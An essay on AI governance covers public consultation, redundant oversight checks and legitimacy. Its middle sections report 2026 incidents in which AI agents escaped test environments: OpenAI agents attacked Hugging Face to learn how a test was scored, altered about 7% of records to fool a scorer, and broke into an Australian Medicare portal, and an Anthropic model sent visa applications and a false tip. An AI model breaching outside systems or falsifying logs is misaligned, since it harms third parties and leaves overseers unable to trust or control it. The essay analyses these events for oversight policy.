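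European leaders had no duty to act on the messages from the Belgian citizens' assembly, and the timing made them easy to set aside. Governments and the European Parliament had settled the content of the AI Act, the most important European decision on AI, in December 2023. Parliament approved it in March 2024, while the assembly was still meeting. The assembly could speak about future priorities, but it was too late to change the Act.

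A citizens' assembly can contribute to legal change when politicians have to respond to it, as happened in Ireland. Before an assembly of 99 members and a chair considered the country's ban on abortion, parliament had resolved that the government would respond to each of the assembly's recommendations. The assembly had no power to change the constitution itself. It recommended change in 2017, a parliamentary committee examined its report, and voters repealed the ban in a referendum the next year.

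### Does participation without power only lend approval?

Critics have suspected for decades that consultation can leave decisions unchanged. In 1969 Sherry Arnstein, an American who had worked on federal urban programmes, ranked forms of participation on a ladder from manipulation at the bottom to citizen control at the top. She put consultation in the middle, under "tokenism". She argued that participation without a share of power lets those in charge claim that they considered all sides while they keep things as they are.

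Cohen and Suzor apply this to AI companies and describe two ways a company can limit the influence of public participation. It can leave people out, which is hard to avoid with a general-purpose model because almost anyone might be affected. It can also restrict the agenda. They cite interviews with AI practitioners that found companies tend to ask the public for quick opinions on narrow questions and seldom involve people early enough to influence what gets built.

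The lab exercises closely match the second problem. Anthropic and OpenAI asked people how a chatbot should behave, which a lab can change at little cost. They did not ask whether to release a particular model, how fast to develop the next one or how much risk to accept on everyone's behalf, where a different answer could cost a lab billions.

The charge is plainly right that the participants had no power, but it is less clear that their participation won anyone's approval. Aaronson and Moreno cite an OECD survey in which only 32% of people thought their government was likely to adopt opinions expressed in a public consultation. If officials hold consultations to make the public feel heard, they are not doing it well. Most people have probably never heard of the labs' exercises, so those would have little effect as propaganda.

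Defenders of participation can reply that it improves decisions even if the participants have no power. Ordinary people notice things that specialists overlook, and a sensible company or agency will use a good idea wherever it comes from. Anthropic's experiment is decent evidence for this. About half of the public's constitution was new, the resulting model was less biased and no less capable, and Anthropic voluntarily used a principle about disability in a commercial product.

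But Anthropic had no strong reason to refuse, since less bias and more respect for disabled users are good for business. The example shows that participation without power can work when the public and the company want much the same thing. It gives little reassurance to people whose wishes would cost the company money. The writers and artists who worried about copyright in 2025 were in that position, and the plan gave them nothing.

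Cohen and Suzor propose making decisions easier to contest. People need to be able to organise, get information that the company doesn't control, and take their complaints to someone independent of it. They also see a place for protest outside official channels, and mention activists in San Francisco who put traffic cones on the bonnets of driverless cars. A lab's panel of 1,000 strangers has none of these advantages. After the survey, its members couldn't easily find one another if the lab ignored them.

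Giving the participants the final decision would create other problems. Commenters are self-selected, and their views on open models may well have differed from the majority's. People chosen by lot are more representative, but the public didn't elect them and can't vote them out. It is hard to see why sixty of them should be able to halt or approve a training run that affects the whole world.

A duty to reply to recommendations seems a better place to start. Before asking for advice, a lab or agency could promise to publish every recommendation and say which ones it will follow, with reasons, by a fixed date. It would keep the final decision, but it could no longer take credit for consulting people without showing what they recommended and how it responded. For a lab, the main drawback would be the embarrassment of rejecting recommendations publicly. An independent organisation should choose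 the participants, who should be free to add questions, including ones about expensive measures.

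## When one check fails, do the others catch it?

Labs, government institutes, auditors and hearings all have serious weaknesses, and they can make up for one another's failures only if they fail for different reasons. If they do, an institute or an auditor may notice a danger that a lab overlooks, and a court may step in when everybody else has failed.

### The case for overlap

Martin Landau, an American political scientist, made the classic case for overlapping offices in *Redundancy, Rationality, and the Problem of Duplication and Overlap* (1969). He argued that an organisation can be more reliable than any of its members, provided that one member's failure doesn't cause another's. Engineers duplicate parts for this reason. A car with two separate brake circuits can still stop when one leaks. Landau was answering administrative reformers who wanted to abolish offices that did the same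 work as others, because they saw duplication as waste. He saw the American constitution as deliberately redundant, with two chambers of Congress, a presidential veto and courts that can strike down laws.

Elinor Ostrom, who shared the 2009 Nobel prize in economics, studied polycentric governance, in which several formally independent public bodies have authority over the same problem. In the 1970s she and her colleagues compared police departments in American cities, where reformers hoped to merge dozens of small forces into a few big ones. In her Nobel lecture, *Beyond Markets and States*, she recalled that they had found no large department that outperformed smaller ones in similar neighbourhoods across several measures.

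Landau and Ostrom give good reasons not to rely on a single AI regulator. It could be wrong, or a new government could silence it, as the White House did when it stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments. California could still go to court, and the European Commission could still demand records. But an auditor that a lab can dismiss is not an independent centre in Ostrom's sense, because the police forces she studied could act on their own authority. Counting every organisation that examines a model therefore exaggerates how polycentric AI governance is.

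### What three checks miss

Suppose three checkers look for the same faults and each misses 20% of them. If their mistakes are unrelated, the chance that all three miss a given fault is 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.008, or 0.8%, so together they would catch 99.2% of faults.

Now suppose that in 10% of cases the lab's evidence doesn't show the fault, perhaps because the logs are incomplete. All three checkers rely on that evidence, so they all miss these faults. In the other 90% of cases they do as well as before. Together they miss 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.107, or 10.7% of faults, about 13 times the earlier 0.8%. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, in which a single cause makes several checks fail at once.

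The obvious improvements hardly help:

| Change | Faults that everyone misses |
|---|---|
| None | 10.7% |
| Add a fourth checker like the others | 10.1% |
| Halve each checker's own miss rate, to 10% | 10.1% |
| Halve the share of faults that the lab's evidence hides, to 5% | 5.8% |
| Give one of the three checkers its own source of evidence | 2.7% |

In the last row, one checker still misses 20% of faults but no longer shares the others' blind spot. This change helps more than adding a fourth checker who reads the same logs.

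A common cause is also easy to overlook. In this example, each checker alone misses 28% of faults. Someone who knew only that figure and assumed the checks were independent would cube it and expect 2.2% of faults to get past all three, about a fifth of the true share.

Scott Sagan, a Stanford political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, argues in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that extra guards can make a nuclear site less secure, partly because each guard leaves more of the work to the others. Suppose the three checkers relax in this way and each now misses 40% of faults. Together they miss 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 6.4%, while two careful checkers who each miss 20% would miss only 4%. With these figures, adding the third checker reduces the share of faults missed only if each of the three misses less than about 34%.

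Sagan describes two further dangers, which are that people who feel protected may take bigger risks and that each additional guard could turn out to be the thief. AI has an equivalent of the second, because every outside team that runs a dangerous model with its safeguards off is another place from which the model could do harm. This happened at the UK AI Security Institute in 2026. Nobody has measured how much AI testers relax when they know that others will test the same model, so the 40% figure is only an illustration.

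### The agent incidents of 2026

In 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) repeatedly reached external computers while labs were training or testing them. These incidents were an unplanned test of the combined checks by labs, regulators, auditors and public hearings.

| | OpenAI and Hugging Face | OpenAI and Medicare | Anthropic's four access cases | Anthropic's visa applications |
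|---|---|---|---|---|
| When it happened | 8 to 13 July | 18 June, US time | During tests | One in May, 19 in August |
| Who noticed first | Hugging Face | OpenAI, in a later review | Anthropic | Anthropic |
| When the lab knew | 20 July | By 12 August | Before it announced them | Late September |
| When a government knew | 21 July at the latest | 10 September, when OpenAI emailed an agency | When Anthropic announced them, at the latest | 8 October |
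| When the public knew | 16 July; OpenAI's role on 21 July | By 24 September | Three by early August, the fourth by 10 September | 9 October |
| What an outside auditor had seen | No reported finding beforehand; part of the evidence afterwards | No reported finding | No reported finding | No reported finding |
| Who could impose a consequence | A court, if Hugging Face or a public authority sued | Australian authorities, if OpenAI broke a law | A court, if an affected organisation sued | US authorities, if Anthropic broke a law |

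Only Hugging Face noticed an incident before the lab did.

### Hugging Face noticed before OpenAI

OpenAI had several chances to prevent the attack. Months earlier, two employees had emailed top executives that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that testing had to move as quickly as possible to release the models on time, according to a *New York Times* investigation carried by The Straits Times as *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn’t doing enough about security* (2026). Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of the labs, quotes more of the investigation in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident* (Marcus, 2026), including the employees' statement that the company added no security measures in response.

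The models' earlier behavior was also a warning sign. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI saw some of them leave their test environment in late May and let the evaluation continue. In early July, agents caused an outage in one of the company's internal systems. Sabin (2026) wrote in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* that the company had missed some of the signs and failed to act on others.

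The arithmetic above assumes that somebody stops every fault a checker finds. If three independent checkers find 99.2% of faults but the lab acts on only half of what they report, just over 50% of the faults remain. A fourth checker would make almost no difference. The two employees did identify the weakness months in advance, but they could only report it to people who had a deadline to meet.

Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates for what followed:

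- 8 July: the main part of the attack began. It peaked between 11 and 13 July.
- 13 July: Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion.
- 17 July: OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data.
- 19 July: an internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert.
- 20 July: OpenAI found evidence that its own agents were responsible.
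- 21 July: OpenAI said so publicly.

If an auditor, a government institute or a Senate committee had asked OpenAI on 15 July whether its models had attacked another company, OpenAI would have honestly answered no. Every check that depended on the company's knowledge would have failed at once, even if nobody at OpenAI lied. Hugging Face caught the attack because it had records from its own servers. Only one checker in the table has a similarly separate source of evidence.

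OpenAI drew a similar lesson in its technical report, that security controls must be independent of one another. It also reported that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. OpenAI had switched off certain safeguards for the test to measure the models' full capabilities, and relied on the isolated test environment to contain them. The reason was sound, but the decision also illustrates Sagan's point about feeling protected, because trust in one barrier made it seem safe to remove another.

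### The investigators OpenAI invited

OpenAI asked three outside researchers to examine the attack, two from METR and one from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on AI safety. They took no payment. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), discloses more about its limits than most audits do. The three spent a total of six days working at OpenAI's premises and received more than a thousand unredacted records of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report except a description of the investigation's scope and terms. The investigators say that, apart from cuts they mention in the text, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

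OpenAI also set the dates for the investigation, which mattered more than the cuts. The investigators concentrated on 7 to 13 July. Their scope excluded the warnings in May, OpenAI's own investigation, its planned repairs and a later attack by agents on OpenAI's infrastructure. They found signs that another group of agents had resumed some of the same activity after 13 July, but didn't look into it because it fell outside the agreed dates. They hadn't seen OpenAI's account before both reports came out on 26 August, so their report can't confirm it.

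This was still much better than having only OpenAI's account. For example, the outside investigators corrected many news reports, which had said that the agents attacked Hugging Face to steal the answers to a test. They concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. An investigation of one week in July could explain how the agents behaved, but not why OpenAI had let the tests go on in May, which is the part people at the company would have to answer for.

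The investigators also found that the agents had altered small parts of about 7% of the records evaluated. As far as the investigators could tell, the agents were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than people. But those records are the main evidence that a lab, an auditor or a court would use to find out what an agent did. If models learn to falsify them well, the 10% in the example above could become much larger without even the lab knowing.

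### Twelve weeks to an inbox in Canberra

On 18 June (US time), an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It obtained public and non-public files. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records or other personal information.

Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, did not notice the breach. OpenAI found it only after the discovery of the Hugging Face attack led the company to review billions of training and test runs. Its security team had documented the breach by 12 August, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which is based on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament.

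The company then waited 29 days to tell anyone in Australia. Richard Marles, then acting prime minister, met Sam Altman in early September and says Altman did not mention the breach (*Guardian*, cited in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email*, 2026). Altman may not have known about it. OpenAI says it wanted to complete its investigation before giving a detailed account, but accepts that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner.

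On 10 September, OpenAI finally emailed an address that Services Australia keeps for security tips from the public. Staff checked that inbox once a day and opened the message almost 36 hours after it arrived. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September but didn't contact OpenAI for details until 22 September. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard nine days after the email. The institute is the only body in the country with specialists in this kind of problem. The government had made the breach public by 24 September, as Coker (2026) reported in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*.

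OpenAI caused most of the delay, but not all of it. A lab that finds a serious intrusion into a government system should call that government, and the government should have a designated contact to take the call. Neither OpenAI nor the government had arranged this in advance, although setting up a phone contact would have cost almost nothing compared with another round of model testing.

### Twenty visa applications

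CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* described three incidents, each at a different organisation, and Muncaster's *Anthropic Reveals Yet Another Cybersecurity Incident* (2026) reported a fourth on 10 September. Mascellino notes that Meta had also disclosed an incident in which a model reached beyond its test environment.

A model that Anthropic was testing sent one visa application to the US State Department in May and 19 more in August, using the form on the department's public website. Anthropic discovered this in late September. It told the department on 8 October and the White House task force on AI the next day, according to *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate* (Curi, Caputo and Fried, 2026). A State Department official said that the department had processed none of the applications and that the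 model had not hacked anything. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about an unsolved murder.

The applications seem to have caused no harm, but nobody outside Anthropic appears to have recognised what they were. The department was watching for people who lie on visa forms and had no particular reason to suspect an AI company's test. METR had staff inside Anthropic from 12 August, so at least some of the incidents probably took place shortly before or during their stay. But METR was there to measure how fast Anthropic's research was accelerating, and an auditor can miss incidents unrelated to its assignment even when it has staff on site and good access.

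The task force told Anthropic that it expected "immediate and full transparency" towards the public and those affected, and warned all AI companies against reporting late. Anthropic published a report that evening but left out the names of the affected systems. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Revises AI Evaluations After Visa Applications, False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that by early December the company had revised how it evaluates models.

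### Which gaps did somebody fill?

Other parties made up for some of what the labs missed or left out. Hugging Face detected the attack, stopped the part that affected it and told the public before OpenAI knew it was to blame. It also published a technical account on 29 July, four weeks before OpenAI's. Forlini found Hugging Face's account more technical, with evidence from the company's systems that OpenAI's did not match. In Australia, the emails became public on 23 November because Senator Fatima Payman had asked for them. In the US, the State Department and the Philadelphia police revealed which offices had received the false applications and the false tip. Each of these parties had its own evidence or authority and could act without a lab's invitation.

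In other cases, another check caught the failure too late to help much. OpenAI's review found the Australian Medicare breach eight weeks after it happened, and Anthropic found the first visa application about four months after it entered the State Department's system. Disclosure times also varied. OpenAI admitted its role in the Hugging Face attack one day after finding the evidence, but took 29 days to disclose the Medicare breach. Anthropic took roughly two weeks to disclose the visa applications. The Hugging Face attack was much more serious, which may fully explain why OpenAI disclosed it faster. But Hugging Face had also already gone public and might soon have traced the attack to OpenAI, whereas nobody outside OpenAI knew about the Medicare breach. If a lab reports faster when it expects an outsider to find out anyway, independent detection is valuable even when the lab notices first.

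Some gaps remained open throughout. Apparently no one outside OpenAI had heard the employees' warnings, so no one outside could act on them. No outside party checked the unreleased research model that did much of the damage, and Constantin notes that Europe's rules may not cover it. That is probably because the AI Act's duties mostly concern models that a company puts on the market. Incident-reporting laws in California and Europe require labs to notify officials, which would not necessarily have alerted Hugging Face or Services Australia any sooner. OpenAI decided to pause its training later in the summer, but nobody else had ordered it to. By early December, no company had paid a penalty for telling the victims late.

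Overlapping checks were therefore more useful for finding out what had happened than for preventing it. It is somewhat reassuring that several parties can reconstruct an attack in detail within seven weeks, but that would be a poor defence against a model that could do irreversible damage within hours.

### Lawsuits as a fallback

When every earlier check has failed, somebody can still sue, as the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology did when it sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The nonprofit's central claim is that "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*).

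Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) explains that the suit relies on California's computer crime law, which forbids anyone to knowingly access a computer, or cause someone else to access it, without permission. A second law, in force since 1 January 2026, prevents companies that developed or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously, so OpenAI can't use that defense.

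The nonprofit still faces two obstacles. The first is showing that OpenAI acted "knowingly". According to Law360's *OpenAI Knew AI Was Rogue Before Hugging Face, Suit Says*, the complaint alleges that OpenAI knew hundreds of agents were out of hand and lacked proper safeguards. The employees' emails and the warnings in May would support that, and Marcus expects anybody who sues to make the newspaper's story their first exhibit. But OpenAI says it learned about the attack on Hugging Face only after it was over, so the court may have to decide whether knowing about a danger counts as knowingly causing a break-in. The second obstacle is that the law against blaming the AI refers to harm "to the plaintiff", and the agents attacked Hugging Face, not the nonprofit. OpenAI could argue that the law doesn't help a plaintiff who suffered no harm.

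Hugging Face would not have the second problem, but its chief executive, Clément Delangue, decided not to sue. TechSpot's *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack* reports that he instead asked for $100 million worth of computing power and complete records of what the models had done. The bargain may be sensible for Hugging Face, which has OpenAI as a customer. The public's interest is different, because a private settlement can compensate the victim without establishing what the lab did wrong or protecting future victims.

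A public prosecutor can act without waiting for the victim to sue. California's attorney general sued OpenAI in November, and the company replied that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI", as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents*. OpenAI's objection has some basis, since Anthropic and Meta have had incidents too. It is a weak defence, because the attack on Hugging Face was far more serious than anything those companies have disclosed, and because their incidents don't excuse OpenAI's. But the objection does identify a limit of lawsuits as oversight, which is that a prosecutor picks one case, usually the worst one known, and nobody examines the rest.

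Lawsuits have an advantage over audits because each side can usually demand documents from the other and question its staff under oath before a trial. OpenAI told the researchers from METR and Redwood which week to study, but it couldn't impose that limit on a judge. A lawsuit could therefore reach the evidence about May that the invited investigation left out. But lawsuits are slow, so the evidence would probably emerge after the models in question had become obsolete, and the parties could settle before the public saw any of it.

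The threat of being sued might also make labs more careful, but only if they expect victims to find out. Suppose that an escaped model does $10 million of damage to others, and that the lab has to pay for it in one such escape out of ten. The lab then expects to pay $1 million per escape, so it would not spend $3 million on a safeguard that would prevent $10 million of damage. Courts could correct this by making the lab pay ten times the damage in the cases they hear, but judges are reluctant to do so. Otherwise, more victims need to find out, and the reporting system that the White House task force is building could help if it also informs victims.

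### The incidents nobody has reported

The evidence above comes from incidents that somebody noticed and made public, so it can't show how often the checks fail. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the attack the most severe that the company has "identified", but the company can't rule out worse ones that it missed. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies. METR wants the labs to log such incidents systematically, and wants independent researchers to investigate the worst of them or at least review the labs' investigations.

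The sample is probably biased in both directions. It leaves out intrusions that neither the lab nor the victim has discovered, which makes the arrangement look better than it is. It also leaves out most of the occasions when a check worked, because a lab that quietly fixes a fault before a test has no incident to announce. Comparing companies is especially risky because a lab with no reported incidents may be safer or may not have looked for them, whereas OpenAI searched billions of old runs and published what it found.

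Biologists have a method for estimating how many fish they haven't caught, and it could also be used to estimate how many intrusions nobody has found. Suppose a lab's own review finds 20 intrusions, outside organisations find 10 from their own records, and five are on both lists. The lab found half of the outsiders' cases, so it probably found about half of all cases. That makes about 40 in total, of which 25 are known and about 15 are still undiscovered.

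The method works only if the two lists are independent. If the outsiders learned of their 10 cases from the lab's announcements, all 10 will be on both lists, and the estimated number of cases the lab missed will be zero. Nobody can yet make a serious estimate for AI, because in the incidents described here the outsiders' list has only one entry, Hugging Face.

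## What would make the whole arrangement legitimate?

Even if the checks on AI caught every intrusion, people could still ask what entitles six companies, a few teams of testers and a task force in Washington to decide how much risk everybody else should bear. This is a question about legitimacy. An arrangement has sociological legitimacy if people accept it, and normative legitimacy if they have good reason to.

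How much the public trusts an institution can differ from how much it deserves that trust. If one town trusted its water inspector because nobody had found out that he takes bribes, and another distrusted an honest inspector because of a false rumour, a survey of public trust would rate the corrupt inspector higher.

### Whom do people trust to oversee AI?

In an August 2024 Pew Research Center survey of 5,410 American adults, 62% had little or no confidence in the US government to regulate the use of AI effectively, and 59% had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use it responsibly. Most of the roughly 1,000 AI experts whom Pew also surveyed shared both doubts.

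People still wanted regulation. In a Pew survey, 58% of the public worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, while 21% worried more that it would go too far. People can consistently think that AI needs rules and doubt that those in charge will write good ones.

Confidence in the United States is low abroad too. In a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries, a median of 55% of people trusted their own country to regulate AI effectively, compared with 53% for the European Union, 37% for the United States and 27% for China. Yet American companies make most of the decisions about frontier models, under American political pressure.

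Pollsters have asked less about auditors. In a 2025 Gallup survey of about 3,000 Americans, roughly seven in ten wanted independent experts to test AI systems for safety. Fewer wanted the government or the companies to do it.

All these surveys predate the attack on Hugging Face and the White House accord, and their wording makes them an imperfect measure of legitimacy. Pew asked whether governments would regulate effectively and whether companies would behave responsibly, which are questions about performance. Someone who thinks Congress has every right to regulate AI but will do it badly would report little confidence. Gallup's result reflects support for "independent experts" in the abstract, which almost everyone likes, but people disagree about whether a group such as METR is independent.

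Abiri (2026) bases the argument of *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* on this difference between performing well and having the right to decide. The main example is social media, which gave far more people a way to publish but still provoked years of conflict over why a handful of firms should set the rules for public speech. Abiri expects something similar with AI. Even if a model behaves exactly as its makers intend, the public could still reject their authority to decide how it should behave.

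Abiri thinks law can help because people tend to accept power that follows public and stable rules. He cites research by Fu, Xu and Zhang in China, where legal form raised the perceived legitimacy of even online censorship, despite the lack of independent courts or guaranteed rights. Signs of fair treatment, such as a chance to be heard, had a larger effect.

The Chinese result supports Abiri's account of how acceptance arises but also exposes a weakness in it. If legitimacy is simply acceptance, a government that makes censorship look lawful has made it more legitimate. Abiri warns against "legitimacy-washing", in which an organisation publishes impressive policies that change little in practice. But when this works, people do accept the organisation, and we need a normative standard to explain what is wrong with that.

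### By, for and with the people

Scholars of the European Union have thought hard about such standards because the EU makes binding rules for hundreds of millions of people, many of whom feel little connection to it. The German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy, which comes from participation by the people, from output legitimacy, which comes from governing effectively for the people. In *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, Vivien Schmidt of Boston University added throughput legitimacy, which comes from governing with the people and depends on whether the process between input and output is efficient, accountable, transparent, inclusive and open to consultation.

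The next table applies the three standards to the parties that oversee AI.

| | Input: do those affected have a say? | Throughput: is the process open and fair? | Output: does it work? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labs | On how a chatbot should behave, but not on whether to release it | They publish their frameworks and can rewrite them | They have stopped some models, mostly after something went wrong |
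| Regulators and testing institutes | Indirectly, through elections | Laws are public; much of the testing is secret | Institutes have found faults that labs then fixed |
| External auditors | No | Each lab negotiates the terms and can redact | They have found errors in labs' reports |
| Hearings and consultations | Yes, for those who get invited or write in | The record is public, but nobody has to reply | They change the agenda more often than the decision |

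Input and output legitimacy can sometimes make up for each other. Hardly anyone has a say over interest rates, but many people accept an independent central bank as long as inflation stays low. Schmidt (2019), in *Is There a Deficit of Throughput Legitimacy in the EU?*, calls throughput legitimacy, the quality of the process, indispensable but no substitute for input or output. Corruption can discredit a good result, but running the process scrupulously doesn't give a say to people who never had one.

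Most recent reforms of AI governance have improved throughput. Labs keep better logs, auditors see more information, and several states require companies to publish their frameworks. If Schmidt is right, further improvements in throughput will not make up for the public's lack of a say.

The labs' best claim to legitimacy is output, meaning the quality of the results, since their staff understand the models better than anyone else. But superior knowledge doesn't by itself give anyone the right to decide for others. The philosopher David Estlund calls the assumption that it does the expert/boss fallacy. The labs could point to central bankers, whom people accept for their expertise, but a legislature gave the central bank its task, and inflation figures come out every month, so the public can soon see whether the experts are failing.

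Nobody can tell from a few years without a catastrophe whether an AI governance arrangement is careful. Suppose a careless arrangement carries a 2% chance of catastrophe each year and a careful one 0.1%. The chance of five years without a catastrophe would be 90% under the careless arrangement and 99.5% under the careful one. Someone who began by thinking the two equally likely would, after those five years, still put the chance of being under the careless one at 48%.

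Good results can lead people to accept how labs handle ordinary harms, such as bad medical advice, because these harms happen often enough to be counted. People can't wait for results on the catastrophic risks that take up most of the labs' frameworks, so they have to judge the process and who had a say in it.

### People who have no vote

Input is especially hard to arrange for frontier AI, because the models affect people in almost every country and there is no world electorate. The philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane faced this difficulty with bodies such as the World Trade Organization. In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (2006), they argued that the consent of states is too weak a test, because many governments don't represent their people, and that global democracy is too demanding, because nobody knows how to build it. Their standard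 lies in between:

- Democratic states consent to the institution and go on consenting.
- It does not persist in serious injustice, such as violating basic human rights.
- It brings benefits that people would otherwise lack. Its claim weakens if a clearly better alternative is within reach.
- Its conduct matches its own stated goals and procedures.
- Outsiders get the information they need to judge all this, and can dispute the terms on which the institution answers for itself.

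Buchanan and Keohane wrote their standard for public institutions, so it needs some adapting to fit an agreement with companies. Still, applying it to the White House accord is more useful than calling the accord "undemocratic". One democratic government agreed to the accord, through its president rather than its legislature. Australia's did not, although an OpenAI agent had broken into its Medicare portal. The accord involves no injustice and is better than no accord. But Europe's law shows that something stronger is possible, which weakens the claim that the accord is the best anyone can do. It will be clearer after the January deadline whether the companies do what they promised.

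The accord does worst on information, because audit findings can stay private. That is a serious failing under this standard, since outsiders who can't see the findings can't tell whether the companies meet the other conditions.

The British legal scholar Julia Black looked at the problem from the overseer's side in *Constructing and Contesting Legitimacy and Accountability in Polycentric Regulatory Regimes* (2008). The paper is about regulators that lack the authority of a state, or share it with others, and have to win acceptance from several audiences. Some people judge such a regulator by whether it follows the law, some by whether it is fair or democratic, and some by its results. Satisfying one audience can mean losing the acceptance of another. The regulator can conform to what an audience wants, try to change those wants, or choose which audience to please.

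METR faces conflicting demands. Anthropic gives it access on the understanding that it will keep commercial secrets confidential, but critics would trust it more if it published more, and some White House officials would prefer evaluators with fewer friends at the labs. CAISI can't satisfy both the researchers who want to read its assessments and the White House, which stopped it from publishing them.

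An overseer will probably try hardest to please whoever can hurt it most. For METR that is the lab, which can withdraw access, and for CAISI it is the White House. Members of the public can do little to either, so their approval probably comes last, even when everyone involved means well.

### Can a whole be legitimate if none of its parts is?

If each party falls short alone, the arrangement's defenders need to show that the parties do better together. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) gives the most systematic account of how far short they fall. It assesses six arrangements using six questions from political theory and rates each answer strong, adequate, strained or failing. Three of the arrangements govern frontier models. A fourth, the US Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) regulation of medical devices that use AI, did better than any of those three.

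| Question | Labs' voluntary commitments | UK AI Security Institute | EU AI Act | FDA, medical devices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legitimacy: does it give reasons that those it binds could accept? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Accountability: can an independent forum get information, demand an explanation and impose consequences? | Failing | Adequate | Strained | Strong |
| Corrigibility: can outsiders correct or halt the AI system? | Strained | Failing | Adequate | Strong |
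| Non-domination: can those affected contest decisions? | Failing | Strained | Strained | Adequate |
| Subsidiarity: is authority at the lowest level that can use it well? | Strained | Adequate | Adequate | Adequate |
| Resilience: does it cope when one part fails? | Failing | Strained | Adequate | Strained |

The idea of non-domination comes from the philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if somebody has unchecked power to interfere in their lives, even if that person is kind. A lab that behaves well therefore still fails this standard unless the people affected by its decisions have some way to challenge them.

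Rost also asks when openness helps. A court can order a company to reveal the formula behind a tool that advises judges on sentencing, and any statistician can then check it. Disclosure does much less good if a model recognises tests and changes its behaviour, or if the lab that releases the evidence also decides what it means. METR's reviews have since eased the second concern a little, because METR, an outsider, interpreted Anthropic's evidence and publicly disagreed with the company.

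The ratings need some caution because one person both designed the questions and answered them, and Rost says that independent raters should repeat the exercise. Six cases also cannot show why frontier AI scores so badly. The models may have advanced beyond what their overseers can handle, or voluntary arrangements may be weak. The second explanation looks at least as good, because the FDA handles more than 1,250 AI devices and does well thanks to ordinary legal powers, such as ordering a recall. Rost concedes that hardly any pattern remains without the voluntary commitments. The paper also appeared in April 2026, before the accord and before the European Commission could enforce its rules on general-purpose models.

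Rost rates each arrangement separately, which is the main limitation when judging whether the whole is legitimate. For example, the UK institute fails on corrigibility because it can't stop a model. But a good tester doesn't need that power if somebody else has it and listens to the tester.

Deliberative democrats hold that a decision's legitimacy depends partly on the quality of the public reasoning behind it. They used to look for this quality in particular forums, such as a parliament or a citizens' jury. In the opening chapter of *Deliberative Systems* (Parkinson and Mansbridge, 2012), Jane Mansbridge and seven other political theorists argue that deliberation in any single forum could not be good enough to legitimate most of what a democracy decides. They propose a systemic approach, which judges the system as a whole as well as its parts.

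One part of a system can then be poor by itself and still be useful to the whole. Heckling in the British House of Commons is bad deliberation, but it rewards members for finding weaknesses in the arguments of a government that otherwise gets its way. Mansbridge and colleagues write that "two wrongs can make a right" when two institutions make up for each other's defects.

A criminal trial shows that a group can make a legitimate decision even when none of its members could be trusted to make it alone. The prosecutor and the defence lawyer are biased by design, the jurors have no training, and the judge usually can't go out and investigate. Together they can reach a verdict that even the loser has some reason to accept, because the rules make each of them listen to the others.

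The parties that oversee AI also each lack something that another has. By the autumn METR knew a great deal about Anthropic, but it could publish only part of what it knew and could not order the company to do anything. The Senate subcommittee had the public's attention but no company records. California's attorney general can demand records but presumably employs few people who could interpret a model's reasoning. METR's president gave the senators some of the missing knowledge when he testified, but he was there because they chose to invite him, and no lab had to respond to what he told them.

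One part of the arrangement can also weaken another. In Britain, citizens' juries on health policy reasoned well but took some influence away from the campaign groups that already spoke for patients. A lab's survey of 1,000 people might do similar damage if legislators treated it as the public's view and stopped listening to anyone else.

Mansbridge and colleagues list five ways in which a whole system can go wrong. Besides entrenched partisanship and the excessive influence of one social group, such as the rich, they describe three that are already visible in AI governance:

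- Parts can be too closely coupled, so that they all think alike and none corrects the others. Evaluators and lab staff often share friends, training and a view of where AI is heading.
- Parts can be decoupled, so that good reasons in one place never reach another. The OpenAI employees who warned about poor monitoring had a good reason, and nobody outside the company heard it.
- One institution can dominate the rest. Labs don't control Congress or the courts, but they control most of the evidence that everyone else would need.

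Giving each party a different job also has a drawback, because the whole arrangement fails if any one of them fails. Suppose an auditor has to find a problem, a committee has to make it public and a regulator has to act on it. If each independently succeeds 80% of the time, all three succeed only about 51% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The arrangement therefore also needs overlap, with more than one party able to do each job.

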